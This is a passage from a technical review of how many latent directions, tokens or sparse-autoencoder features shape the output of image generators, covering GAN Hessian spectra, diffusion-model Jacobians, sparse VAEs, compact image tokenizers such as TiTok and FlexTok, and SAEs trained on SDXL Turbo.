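They sampled between 100 and 1,000 codes from each GAN and found eigenvalues spread over five to ten orders of magnitude. The table shows how many directions it takes to reach each of four shares of the eigenvalue sum. FC6 is a generator that reconstructs images from 4,096 activations of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

| Latent space | Dimensions | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
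|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC6 | 4,096 | 297 | 502 | 661 | 848 |
| BigGAN, whole code | 256 | 10 | 53 | 149 | 224 |
| BigGAN, noise half only | 128 | 29 | 88 | 120 | 127 |
| BigGAN, class half only | 128 | 8 | 38 | 98 | 123 |
| StyleGAN2 faces (512 pixels), Z | 512 | 7 | 17 | 41 | 78 |
| StyleGAN2 faces (512 pixels), W | 512 | 153 | 345 | 471 | 506 |

BigGAN needs 4 percent of its directions at the loosest threshold and 88 percent at the strictest. Neither threshold is based on human vision, so these percentages don't measure how many directions visibly change an image.

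In the BigGAN rows, the noise half of the code needs 29 directions by itself, but the whole code needs only 10. This is probably because changing the object class alters the image much more than changing the noise does, so most of the noise directions fall into the last 1 percent of the sum once the class directions are included. The count of 29 is the relevant one for explaining an image whose class is already fixed, such as why a particular dog faces left.

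The two StyleGAN2 rows describe the same generator producing the same faces. The network that converts Z codes into W codes accounts for the difference. If $M$ is the Jacobian of that network, then

$$H_Z = M^\top H_W M.$$

The conversion stretches some directions and squeezes others, and so adds its own unevenness to that of the layers that draw the picture.

Changing the units of a latent number can alter the count even when the generator stays the same. If two latent numbers affect an image equally, both are needed to reach 99 percent of the eigenvalue total. If the second is then expressed in units a tenth as large, a unit step in it has a tenth of the effect, and its eigenvalue falls to a hundredth of the first one's. The first number alone then accounts for just over 99 percent of the total.

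Codes in Z come from a standard normal distribution and vary equally in every direction, so a unit step is a natural measure of change. Codes in W vary more in some directions than in others, but an eigenvalue gives the effect of a full unit step even where the codes hardly vary. The count of 153 may therefore include directions that contribute little to the variety of faces the generator produces. Weighting each direction by how much the codes vary along it would make the comparison with Z fairer.

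### Why random directions hide the unevenness

If a few directions matter so much, it may seem odd that people who experiment with GANs don't notice at once. Wang and Ponce's explanation is that a random direction is a blend of all the eigenvectors. The squared rate of change along a direction $v$ is

$$\alpha(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{v^\top v} = \sum_i c_i \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue and $c_i$ is the share of $v$'s squared length that lies along the $i$-th eigenvector. The shares add up to 1. For a random $v$ in $n$ dimensions each share averages $1/n$, so $\alpha$ averages out to the mean eigenvalue. Each share has a variance of $2(n-1)/(n^2(n+2))$, and each pair has a covariance of $-2/(n^2(n+2))$. Putting these into the sum gives

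$$\text{Var}(\alpha) = \frac{2}{n+2}\,\text{Var}(\lambda).$$

Random directions in BigGAN's 256-dimensional latent space all seem to change an image by about the same amount, because each lies partly along the few eigenvectors with the largest effect. The standard deviation of the squared change is about 11 times smaller across random directions than across eigenvectors. On average, 4 percent of a random direction's squared length lies along the top ten eigenvectors, but that 4 percent produces 99 percent of the average squared change.

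StyleGAN2's training penalizes differences in $\alpha$ between random directions, which should push the generator towards treating all directions alike. Wang and Ponce expect the penalty to have a limited effect, because those differences are small even when the eigenvalues are extremely uneven.

### Training makes the spectrum steeper

A stack of layers might produce uneven eigenvalues regardless of what it has learned, so as a control, Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer. This keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement. Most of the shuffled GANs had flatter spectra and smaller top eigenvalues. In the trained BigGAN, later layers also strongly amplify the directions that the first layers amplify most. This alignment disappears in the shuffled version. So the steepness of the spectrum depends on how training arranged the weights. The shuffled spectra were still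 not completely flat, and some of the unevenness may come from the architecture.

Wang and Ponce tested whether the same directions matter for different images by taking the eigenvectors of $H$ at one latent code and measuring how fast the image changed along them at another. On a logarithmic scale, these rates correlated with the second code's own eigenvalues at 0.93 on average for BigGAN, 0.62 to 0.73 for the StyleGAN models' Z spaces, and 0.87 to 0.90 for their W spaces. On a linear scale, where the largest eigenvalues dominate, the BigGAN correlation was 0.66. The division between strong and weak directions is therefore fairly stable across the latent space, but the exact strengths vary more.

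The weak directions also make it hard to identify a single direction for a given change. Adding a weak direction to one that turns a head gives another direction that turns the head, a little more slowly. Wang and Ponce tested this on directions that Voynov and Babenko had found by a different method in a 512-dimensional face GAN. When they kept only the part of each direction in the span of the top 60 eigenvectors, the edits looked very similar to the originals.

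A search experiment also supports a moderately short list of directions. Wang and Ponce used FC6 to find images that strongly activate chosen units in AlexNet. Cutting the search from 4,096 dimensions to 500 did not reduce the highest activations. Five hundred is close to the 502 directions at the 99.9 percent threshold and well above the 297 at 99 percent, but fewer might also have been enough.

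### What people could see

Wang and Ponce showed 185 participants images from four GANs, with each image changed along one latent direction, and asked whether they saw a difference. Participants reported a change for 93.5 percent of the top-ten directions, 48.5 percent of the bottom-ten directions, and 89.8 percent of random directions perpendicular to the top 15 eigenvectors.

This last result is evidence against the idea that only a few directions visibly change an image. People saw a change almost as often for directions outside the top 15 as for those in the top ten, although the steps along the top directions were five to ten times smaller. The study therefore suggests that many directions can visibly change an image, but the top ones do so with a shorter step.

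It doesn't give the number of visible directions either. A random direction outside the top 15 mixes hundreds of eigenvectors, and the visible change may come from only a few dozen of them. Some reported changes for the bottom directions may also be false alarms, since people who have to look for a change sometimes think they see one.

People who noticed a change rated the effects of the top directions as more consistent across pictures (6.72 out of 9) than those of the random directions (6.42) or the bottom ones (6.12). However, they found the top directions no easier to describe than the random ones. A large eigenvalue suggests that a direction influences the image, but it is only a weak sign that the direction has a simple meaning.

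### Two earlier routes to similar directions

Two groups had already found useful directions in 2020 without computing $H$. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they sampled many codes in Z, converted them to W and applied PCA there. This measures how much the codes vary, not how much the image changes.

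In the generators studied, only the first 20 components made large changes to layout and viewpoint. For StyleGAN2, the first 100 of the 512 components were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 made subtle but perceptible changes. The number of components that visibly change an image is therefore 20, 100 or 512, depending on whether we count large changes to layout and viewpoint, changes to overall appearance, or all perceptible changes.

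Härkönen and colleagues also compared principal components with random directions in a cat generator. When they randomized the first eight components and held the other 504 fixed, the pose and camera angle changed while the cat's appearance stayed roughly the same. Randomizing eight randomly chosen directions instead changed almost nothing. This is better evidence than a local rate of change, because the changes were large and involved several directions at once.

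*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, a method that needs no sampled images. A GAN's first operation on the code is typically $y = Az + b$, so moving the code by $\delta$ changes $y$ by $A\delta$ from any starting point. SeFa ranks directions by the size of this change, using the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$. This is the same calculation as for $H$, but it leaves out the rest of the generator. It works because later layers of a trained GAN amplify many of the same directions, as Wang and Ponce later showed by comparing layers. *OptGAN* (2022) describes both methods as forms of PCA, one on the codes and the other on the weights.

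Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators how many of the top 50 directions produced an obvious change in the image, for different groups of layers in five generators. The count for the cat generator was 14 in the earliest layers, 21 in the middle layers and 47 in the last layers. Counts across all five generators ranged from 9 to 48. The last layers mostly control colour in their car example. Almost every direction tested in these layers could matter, and the true number may be higher than 50.

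The number of directions is not the same as the number of concepts. SeFa failed to find a separate direction for eyeglasses. Shen and Zhou attribute this to glasses not being a large variation, so a method that looks for the largest changes misses them. A ranking by $H$ has the same weakness. Principal components can also combine several changes. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace's edits were of high quality but sometimes highly entangled.

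### Diffusion models have a different list at each step

For a diffusion model, the full calculation would require differentiating through every denoising step. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives 100 steps as an example and notes that this could require a lot of computation for large models. Many studies therefore examine a single step.

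In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) computed the Jacobian of the activations in the U-Net's middle block with respect to the noisy image. They moved the noisy image along one of the Jacobian's strongest directions at a single step, then let denoising continue. Moves at the start of denoising changed broad attributes such as age or species, and later moves changed details such as nose colour.

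The directions also changed between steps, with more coarse patterns in early ones and more fine detail in later ones. At the first step, different pictures had similar sets of directions, so an edit found on one picture also worked on another. At 60 percent of the starting noise level, the sets differed more and the transferred edits were less satisfactory. The directions also depended on the prompt. With the prompt "lion", all the top directions produced lion-like changes. A diffusion model therefore needs a list of directions for each step, and often for each picture and prompt, whereas a GAN can have one approximate list for its whole code space.

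Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the directions in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*. They used the Jacobian of the model's prediction of the clean image with respect to the noisy image. They defined its *numerical rank* as the smallest number of directions that account for more than 98 percent of the sum of its squared singular values (the eigenvalues of $H$). On a noise scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), every model they tested had a rank below a tenth of the total number of dimensions at noise levels between 0.2 and 0.7. Near both ends of the scale, the rank was close to the total.

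A tenth is still a large number of directions. DeepFloyd IF, one of the models, first generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values, so the limit is about 1,229 directions. "Low rank" here means few compared with the number of pixel values, but still too many for a person to go through one by one. The threshold is also slightly looser than Wang and Ponce's 99 percent.

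The rise near the clean end occurs because, when hardly any noise is left, the best prediction is almost the input itself, so nearly every change to the input carries over to the prediction. At the noisy end, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that a text-to-image model's spectrum flattens as the noise increases.

An experiment on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast flow-matching model, suggests that a few directions can stand out even when the spectrum is flat. In *JIVE*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimated the four directions in the starting noise that most affect the predicted final image. The noise has 65,536 values and a typical length of 256. A push of length 12 within those four directions raised the average pixel distance between pictures for the same prompt from 324 to 458 on the easiest group of prompts. An approximation to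 these directions that takes less compute also did consistently better than random pushes. As variety increased, an image-quality score fell from 0.668 to 0.602.

Two other studies of the starting noise also found that some directions matter much more than others. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) computes the strongest directions for the entire path from noise to image. Moving along the first few of these directions changes the shape of an aeroplane but keeps it recognisable as one. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks directions by how much the training images vary along them. In a generator of 64-by-64 faces, rescaling the noise in the top 50 or 200 directions altered the face, while rescaling it in the bottom 200 had little visible effect. The comparison leaves out most of the directions, which lie between these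 two groups, because each picture has 12,288 values.

The VAE decoder in many current models is also more sensitive to some latent directions than others. According to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025), the decoder's largest singular values seem to correspond to fine, high-frequency pixel changes. A direction that changes the texture of a sweater can therefore have a larger singular value than one that changes the person wearing it.

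### Do images simply have few ways to vary?

One explanation for short lists is that the images themselves vary in few independent ways, a number known as their *intrinsic dimension*. A photograph of a face can differ in pose, age or lighting, but most arbitrary changes to its pixels would no longer give a face. A generator that has learned this should respond mainly to directions that lead to other plausible faces. (Some VAEs go further and leave part of their code unused.)

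Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised dataset. They assume that the images lie in $K$ flat subspaces perpendicular to one another, with dimensions $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The Jacobian of the ideal denoiser then satisfies

$$\text{rank}(J) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

at every noise level above zero. Real denoisers break this rule near both ends, where the measured rank is almost full, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap. The theorem makes low rank unsurprising at the middle noise levels but doesn't predict a number for real photographs.

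Wang and Ponce note that several GANs trained on faces have top directions for the same changes, including head direction, gender and age, despite their different architectures. This suggests that the training data shapes these directions. They also mention another possible explanation, that gradient descent aligns a network's layers and so makes it respond more strongly to some directions than others, whatever the data. The proof they cite for this concerns simplified linear classifiers. The shuffled-weight control can't separate the two explanations, because shuffling destroys both what the network learned about faces and any alignment that training produced.

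*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) compares three diffusion transformers and finds that the better generators have larger eigenvalues and a wider spectrum, especially in the early and middle denoising steps. The smallest model produces similar pictures from all the inputs near a given noisy image, while the better ones produce very different pictures. A model may therefore have few directions that visibly change an image partly because of what it has failed to learn, and not only because the data has a low intrinsic dimension.

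### Why a local count can fail for large moves

$H$ describes small steps. In *Determinism of Randomness* (2025), the bound on how much an image's meaning can change after a step $\Delta z$ has the form

$$\text{change} \le a\,\|P\Delta z\| + C\,\|\Delta z\|^2,$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the step along sensitive directions, and $a$ and $C$ are constants. For a step along an insensitive direction, the first term is zero but the second remains. It is negligible for tiny steps, but it grows with the square of the length. The bound itself holds only for sufficiently small steps.

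The rate at which an output changes near one input can badly mispredict the effect of a larger step. Suppose a generator takes a single number $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its outputs form two tight clusters around $-1$ and $1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If larger inputs always give larger outputs, $z = 1$ gives an output of about 1.05, which changes by only 0.14 per unit of $z$. At that rate, moving to $z = -1$ should lower the output to about 0.78, but it falls to $-1.05$ because the output switches clusters at $z = 0$. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, prove for a diffusion model of this kind that the rate at which neighbouring points separate at the midpoint grows without limit as the clusters narrow.

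They also looked for such boundaries in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose three random noise codes, generated 60,000 pictures from the plane through them, and repeated this for two more planes, all with the same prompt. The planes contained regions of similar pictures with abrupt borders between them. At one border, steps of about $10^{-5}$ switched the picture between a mountain and a lion, and magnifying the border revealed similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales.

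Rounding may be partly responsible for the finest of these patterns. Lobashev and colleagues magnified down to $10^{-8}$, which they give as the limit of 16-bit arithmetic, but 16-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.001 apart. A much smaller step could change the input only by making some of its values round differently. Rounding would not account for the borders themselves, which the two-cluster argument also predicts. Park and colleagues had already reported that some of their edits to Stable Diffusion caused abrupt changes.

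This does not necessarily conflict with Chen, Zhang and colleagues' finding that the denoiser is almost linear even for steps of length 40 at a noise level of about 0.7. They tested the prediction from a single denoising step, and later denoising steps can magnify a small difference. They also compared whole predicted pictures instead of the changes between them, so a step that barely alters the picture would score as nearly linear. In a low-rank model, most random steps barely alter the picture.

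GANs have a milder version of the same problem. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that adds wrinkles to adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's, so someone who tested it only on children would leave it off the list. In the diffusion planes, Lobashev and colleagues found that the smoothest path between two pictures was nearly straight inside a region and bent at the borders. A local list may therefore work well for adjusting the mountain, but a researcher who computed the list far from the border would not discover the lion.

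## Generators trained to use few latents

The GANs that Wang and Ponce measured were not trained to rely on a few directions, and StyleGAN2's training even discourages it. Other researchers train networks to use few latents, either by penalizing each latent the network uses or by hiding part of the code from the decoder. Their studies can show that a few components are enough for a network trained under such a limit, but they can't show that an ordinary generator works this way.

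### Latents that a VAE stops using

A VAE can end up with few useful latents without anyone intending it. With a standard normal prior, the penalty in its training objective is a sum of separate charges, one for each coordinate of the code. For a coordinate with mean $m$ and spread $s$, the charge is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right).$$

The KL penalty on a coordinate is zero only when its mean $m$ is 0 and its standard deviation $s$ is 1. A coordinate therefore avoids the penalty entirely only if the encoder outputs these same values for every picture, in which case it carries no information. Suppose a coordinate's mean varies around zero with a variance of 0.99 across pictures, and its standard deviation is always 0.1. The penalty then averages $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the coordinate improves the reconstruction term $R(x)$ by less than that, the VAE does better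 by encoding it less precisely or dropping it.

With a linear decoder, the cut-off is exact. If $R(x)$ treats pixel errors as random noise with a fixed variance $v$, the VAE uses a latent for a direction only if the variance $\lambda$ of the training pictures in that direction is greater than $v$. For directions with variances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04, the VAE uses two latents at $v = 0.5$ and three at $v = 0.1$. Multiplying the penalty by a weight $\beta$, as many VAEs do, has the same effect as multiplying $v$ by $\beta$. So the number of latents in use depends on both the training pictures and a setting in the loss.

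When the VAE encodes a picture, an unused latent still takes a random nonzero value, such as 0.8 or −1.3, but the decoder has learned during training not to use it. Counting the latents that equal zero would therefore miss the unused ones.

A common method records the encoder's mean for a latent coordinate on every picture and calls the coordinate an *active unit* if the variance of those means is above a small cut-off, usually 0.01. This gives one count for the whole dataset, not a count for each picture.

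Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, count failed latents in two ways. The first counts a latent as collapsed if its charge is at most 0.01 on at least 95 percent of pictures. The second counts latents whose value is within 0.01 of zero on at least 95 percent of pictures. A latent for hats would count as a failure on the second measure if fewer than 5 percent of the pictures had hats, even if it drew hats well.

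### Making most of the code zero

A sparse prior makes the limit deliberate. The usual choice is the spike-and-slab prior,

$$p(z_i) = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(0,1) + (1-\alpha)\,\delta_0,$$

under which a coordinate is exactly zero with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise follows a normal distribution. In the version of the penalty that Sangari Abiz and colleagues use, switching a coordinate on with certainty costs an extra $\log(1/\alpha)$. That is 4.6 when $\alpha$ is 0.01, while leaving the coordinate off costs only 0.01. The code can therefore have hundreds of coordinates, but a picture should use one only where it helps a lot.

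Sangari Abiz and colleagues add a second penalty to make pictures of the same class share coordinates. The penalty grows as those pictures' on-probabilities differ more. They find that boots, sandals and sneakers then share more coordinates with one another than with other kinds of clothing. The penalty compares only pictures of the same class, so it doesn't directly force this overlap between classes.

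An on-off choice is hard to train because it has no useful derivative. Fallah and Rozell avoid it by thresholding. In one version, the encoder outputs the centre $\mu$ and scale $b$ of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and draws a value from it. If the value lies within $\lambda$ of the centre, it becomes zero. The latent is non-zero with probability

$$e^{-\lambda/b}.$$

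At $\lambda = 0.25$, a latent has an 8 percent chance of being nonzero when $b = 0.1$ and a 29 percent chance when $b = 0.2$, so the encoder turns a latent on by widening its distribution. The threshold also blocks the training signal from the decoder whenever a latent is zero, leaving only the penalty. With the signal blocked, every latent collapsed in all three runs that used 20 draws per picture. About 5 percent collapsed when Fallah and Rozell passed the signal through as if the threshold weren't there.

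Because the draw is random, encoding the same picture twice can activate different latents. Fallah and Rozell increased the overlap between draws by drawing several codes for each training picture and learning only from the best one, but the latents active for a given face may still change from one draw to the next. One of their models had 512 latents for faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with a prior set so that 5 percent of them, or about 26 per face, would be non-zero.

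*Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model* (Li and Han, 2022) reports how much image quality is lost when a generator is trained to use few latents. Its face model has 800 latents and a prior that puts a weight of 1 percent on a wide distribution and 99 percent on a narrow one around zero, so the unused latents are small but not exactly zero. The weight on the wide distribution starts at 100 percent and falls gradually, which gives latents time to learn something before the penalty pushes them toward zero.

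The sparse model's reconstructions scored 49.37 decibels on peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. A standard VAE scored 47.74, and a dense model that finds its codes in a similar way scored 53.56. The sparse model's score corresponds to about 2.6 times the squared error of the dense model.

The ranking in these results is more credible than the PSNR values. A PSNR of 49.37 would put the typical error below one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, which is hard to believe when 800 numbers represent 12,288. A second table in the same paper gives 49.37 for house numbers and 50.17 for faces, the reverse of the first. Li and Han report the 1 percent setting but not the share of latents that the trained model ends up using, so it is unclear how many latents produced this quality.

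### Eight channels at each position

The limit can also apply inside the generator. *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a code of 100 numbers. The first layer turns the code into a 4-by-4 grid with 3,200 channels at each position, and the network keeps only the eight largest values and sets the rest to zero. In each of the next three stages, it keeps the largest quarter of each channel's values.

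Xing and colleagues interpret the result as an AND-OR hierarchy. The choice of channels at a position is an OR, for instance between different kinds of eye. The object is an AND because it combines the parts at all the positions. Each part splits into smaller parts in the same way, down to simple edges and blobs.

A channel at zero passes nothing to the next layer, so each picture uses only some of the connections between layers. All the weights remain, and another picture can use the connections that this one doesn't.

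At most 128 of the first layer's 51,200 values are non-zero, few enough for a person to look through. The later stages keep at most 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 values respectively, so a full account of how those 128 values become a face is far longer.

The limit did not obviously reduce picture quality. Xing and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a vision network's activations on generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. Their model scored 16.62 on faces, against 18.85 for the best of seven other generators, and it also had the lowest score on clothes, cars and bedrooms. But the comparison does not include an FID for the same network without the limit. The training also used a second network as a critic, which may explain some of the advantage.

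For interpretability, they did compare generators with and without the limit, measuring how well the patterns drawn by individual channels match patches of the training pictures. For faces, the score was 0.83 with the limit and 0.33 without it. This makes sense, since a network with only eight channels for an eye has to draw a large part of the eye with each one. The score measures resemblance, not influence, but it suggests that an ordinary generator spreads each part of the image over many more channels.

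### A picture in 32 tokens

An *image tokenizer* is an autoencoder whose code is a sequence of tokens, each an entry in a fixed list called a codebook. A second model learns to generate such sequences, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into images. Most tokenizers assign each token to one square of the image, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels typically takes 256 or 1,024 tokens.

*An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiTok, a tokenizer that does not arrange its tokens in a grid. It adds 32 learned tokens to the image patches, runs everything through a transformer and keeps only the outputs for those 32. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, each token carries 12 bits, so the whole image takes 48 bytes. Yu and colleagues found that more tokens kept improving the reconstruction, but only marginally after 128. They also found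 that a larger network helps most when there are few tokens, evidently because its weights supply some of the information the tokens leave out.

A single token in such a short code can affect the whole picture. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) copied the token at one position from one picture into another. Depending on the position, this transferred the background blur, lighting or sharpness, even between unrelated pictures. Pose transferred only sometimes.

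Longer codes behave differently. In *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?*, Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş (2026) trained tokenizers with 256 tokens and replaced one token at a time with a random codebook entry. Most replacements changed one area of the picture, even in the tokenizer whose tokens have no assigned position. In that tokenizer, replacing a substantial number of the tokens individually hardly changed the picture.

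### How much the decoder fills in

TiTok needs a separate network for each sequence length, but FlexTok (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) handles any length from 1 to 256 tokens through *nested dropout*. For each training picture, the program picks a random length and passes only that many tokens to the decoder, always starting from the first. If all lengths are equally likely, the decoder gets token 1 for every picture, token 129 for half of them and token 256 for one picture in 256.

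This puts high-level content early in the sequence and fine detail late, as *Variable-Length Tokenization via Learnable Global Merging for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. In FlexTok's reconstructions, the first few tokens are enough to show a grey bird or a group of people in colourful clothes. Getting each person's position and clothing right takes many more tokens.

FlexTok's decoder is a generative model that uses flow matching to turn random noise into a picture, guided by the tokens. Schenkel and colleagues used a decoder that produces the picture from the tokens in one pass. The table gives the FID between reconstructed and real pictures for two tokenizers with networks of the same depth and width, both trained on ImageNet with all lengths equally likely.

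| Tokens kept | Flow-matching decoder (Bachmann and colleagues) | One-pass decoder (Schenkel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.97 | 212.21 |
| 32 | 6.48 | 4.48 |
| 256 | 4.01 | 1.67 |

The one-pass decoder is better than the flow-matching decoder with 32 tokens or more but fails completely with four. The two systems also use different codebooks and training losses, so the decoder may not explain the whole gap. But a tenfold difference at four tokens is about what one would expect if the flow-matching decoder generates whatever the tokens leave out.

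Other measurements show the same pattern. In a version of FlexTok trained only on lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 tokens, going from 256 tokens to four raised the FID from 7.22 to 10.39. It also raised the distance from the original picture on DreamSim, a measure of similarity as people judge it, from 0.175 to 0.440. The pictures stayed fairly realistic but no longer showed the same thing as the originals.

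Bachmann and colleagues also generated one token sequence for a text prompt and decoded it from ten different noise samples. With few tokens, the pictures varied a lot. For a simple prompt such as "a red apple", 4 to 16 tokens gave satisfactory results and the variation soon vanished. A more detailed prompt needed all 256. In a test with class labels, the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigned to the right class levelled off at about 32 tokens.

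So eight tokens may be a sufficient set for "a golden retriever" but far too few to specify a particular golden retriever. The token count also excludes the decoder's random noise. FlexTok's decoder starts from 16,384 random numbers, and with those held fixed, a single token from its 64,000-entry vocabulary could produce at most 64,000 different pictures. *Semantic-Aware Prefix Learning for Token-Efficient Image Generation* (2026) includes training cases with no image tokens, where the decoder has only the conditioning information.

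### What it costs to make tokens optional

Unlike the AND-OR generator, FlexTok was compared with the same network trained without nested dropout. The small version of that network scored an FID of 3.28 with all 256 tokens. Nested dropout raised the FID to 4.01 when training used all lengths equally, and to 7.22 when it used powers of two. Training the network to work from a few tokens therefore made its 256-token images somewhat worse.

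Later studies found related drawbacks. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) reports that applying nested dropout to every training picture slightly worsened generation, and applies it to half of them instead. According to *Improving Flexible Image Tokenizers for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), the simple form of the method concentrates most of the information in the early tokens, which then become a bottleneck for the model that generates them.

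The late tokens can end up adding little or nothing. In the one-pass tokenizer from the table, PSNR was 18.15 with both 192 and 256 tokens, so the last 64 contributed about as little as a VAE's unused latents. But the version that Schenkel and colleagues trained without guidance from a pretrained vision network kept improving, from 19.00 to 19.35, so the first result doesn't show that images need no more than 192 tokens.

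The version of FlexTok trained without nested dropout is the closest of these to an ordinary generator. It has the same layers and number of tokens as the version with nested dropout, but Bachmann and colleagues could use it only with all 256 tokens.

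## How many sparse autoencoder features it takes to rebuild an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce a short list of components for an ordinary generator without retraining it. Researchers run the trained generator, save the activations of one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few features. The number of features needed depends on how much error they accept.

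### The encoder and the decoder

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate a picture in a single denoising step. They chose four blocks of its U-Net and recorded what each block adds to the activation at every position of a 16-by-16 grid. Each of these updates is a list $h$ of 1,280 numbers. The encoder turns it into a list $s$ with one value for each feature in the dictionary:

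$$s = \sigma\left(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{act}\right).$$

$W_{enc}$ is a table of learned weights, $b_{pre}$ and $b_{act}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. The decoder then adds up the features that remain:

$$h' = b_{pre} + \sum_j s_j f_j.$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $s_j$ is how strongly it is active. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions together so that $h'$ comes close to $h$. (A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input.)

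The main dictionaries have 5,120 features to represent activations of 1,280 numbers each. A 1,280-dimensional space can't hold that many mutually perpendicular directions, so some features overlap and interfere with one another when they are active together. The design relies on only a few features being active at once.

### Three ways to keep the list short

Ideally, training would minimise the reconstruction error plus a charge for each active feature:

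$$\|h' - h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|s\|_0.$$

$\|s\|_0$ is the number of non-zero values, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. This count has no useful derivative, a problem sparse VAEs also have with on-off choices.

The traditional substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the features' absolute values to the loss. It sets some features to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1, overlaps no other feature, and would rebuild the activation best at a value of $c$. With the penalty, the best value becomes $c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. At $\lambda = 1$, a feature that should have a value of 3 gets 2.5, and one that should have 0.4 gets 0.

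TopK avoids the penalty by keeping the $k$ largest values at each position and setting the others to zero. The researcher chooses $k$ and then measures the reconstruction error, so the number of active features is not a finding about the generator.

BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of features per activation at $k$. For a batch of $N$ activations, it keeps the $Nk$ largest values in the whole batch. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the batch has two activations, one from a face with feature values of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and one from a patch of sky with values of 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the face and 2 and 0.5 for the sky. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, which gives the face three features and the sky one.

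With any of these methods, some features may permanently stop activating during training. Many studies add a second loss that trains these dead features to rebuild what the active ones miss.

### More features, and what they do for the picture

Surkov and colleagues also tested how using the reconstruction affects the generated picture. For 100 random prompts, they replaced one block's update with $h'$ and generated the picture in one step. The table shows two of the four blocks. Down.2.1 comes early in the U-Net and seems to control composition, while up.0.1 comes later and mostly affects colour and texture. EV is explained variance, and LPIPS is the distance between the original picture and the new one.

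| Active per position | Dictionary | EV, down.2.1 | LPIPS, down.2.1 | EV, up.0.1 | LPIPS, up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% | 0.338 | 50.3% | 0.207 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8% | 0.304 | 59.5% | 0.178 |
| 10 | 640 | 62.8% | 0.289 | 58.7% | 0.164 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7% | 0.258 | 67.1% | 0.145 |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9% | 0.229 | 66.7% | 0.120 |
| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8% | 0.219 | 74.2% | 0.110 |

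Each extra feature helps less than the one before. In the larger dictionary for down.2.1, going from 5 to 10 active features adds about 6 points of explained variance, and the next 10 features add only about 5. Making the dictionary eight times as large adds 9 to 12 points in that block without increasing the number of active features at any position, but it also means there are eight times as many features to interpret.

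Explained variance is a poor predictor of how closely the picture matches the original. The SAEs explain more of the variance in down.2.1 than in up.0.1 at every setting in the table, yet replacing down.2.1 changes the picture more. The two measures can also disagree within a block. For down.2.1, 20 features from the small dictionary explain less variance than 10 from the large one (69.9 against 73.7 percent) but give a picture closer to the original (0.229 against 0.258). The same reversal occurs in three of the four blocks. Choosing a dictionary by explained variance alone would probably lead to the wrong choice here, although a hundred prompts is a small sample.

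Rebuilding this one block from ten features per position seems to alter a picture about as much as an intentional edit. The rebuilt pictures have an LPIPS of 0.258, and Yeung and colleagues compared methods of deliberately editing pictures at average distances of 0.15 and 0.25 from the original. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ. Surkov and colleagues describe the changes as minor, but they are not negligible.

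To keep this error out of their editing experiments, Surkov and colleagues add feature directions to the original activation or subtract them from it, and never substitute the reconstruction. This is sensible for editing, but whatever the features fail to capture stays in the activation and helps produce the picture, so a successful edit doesn't show that the listed features are enough to produce it. Their best dictionary for these experiments has 160 active features per position, 16 times as many as their first one.

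### Telling the dictionary which step it is at

Diffusion models pose an extra problem because their activations change as noise is removed. A dictionary that doesn't account for this change may waste features on representing the noise level.

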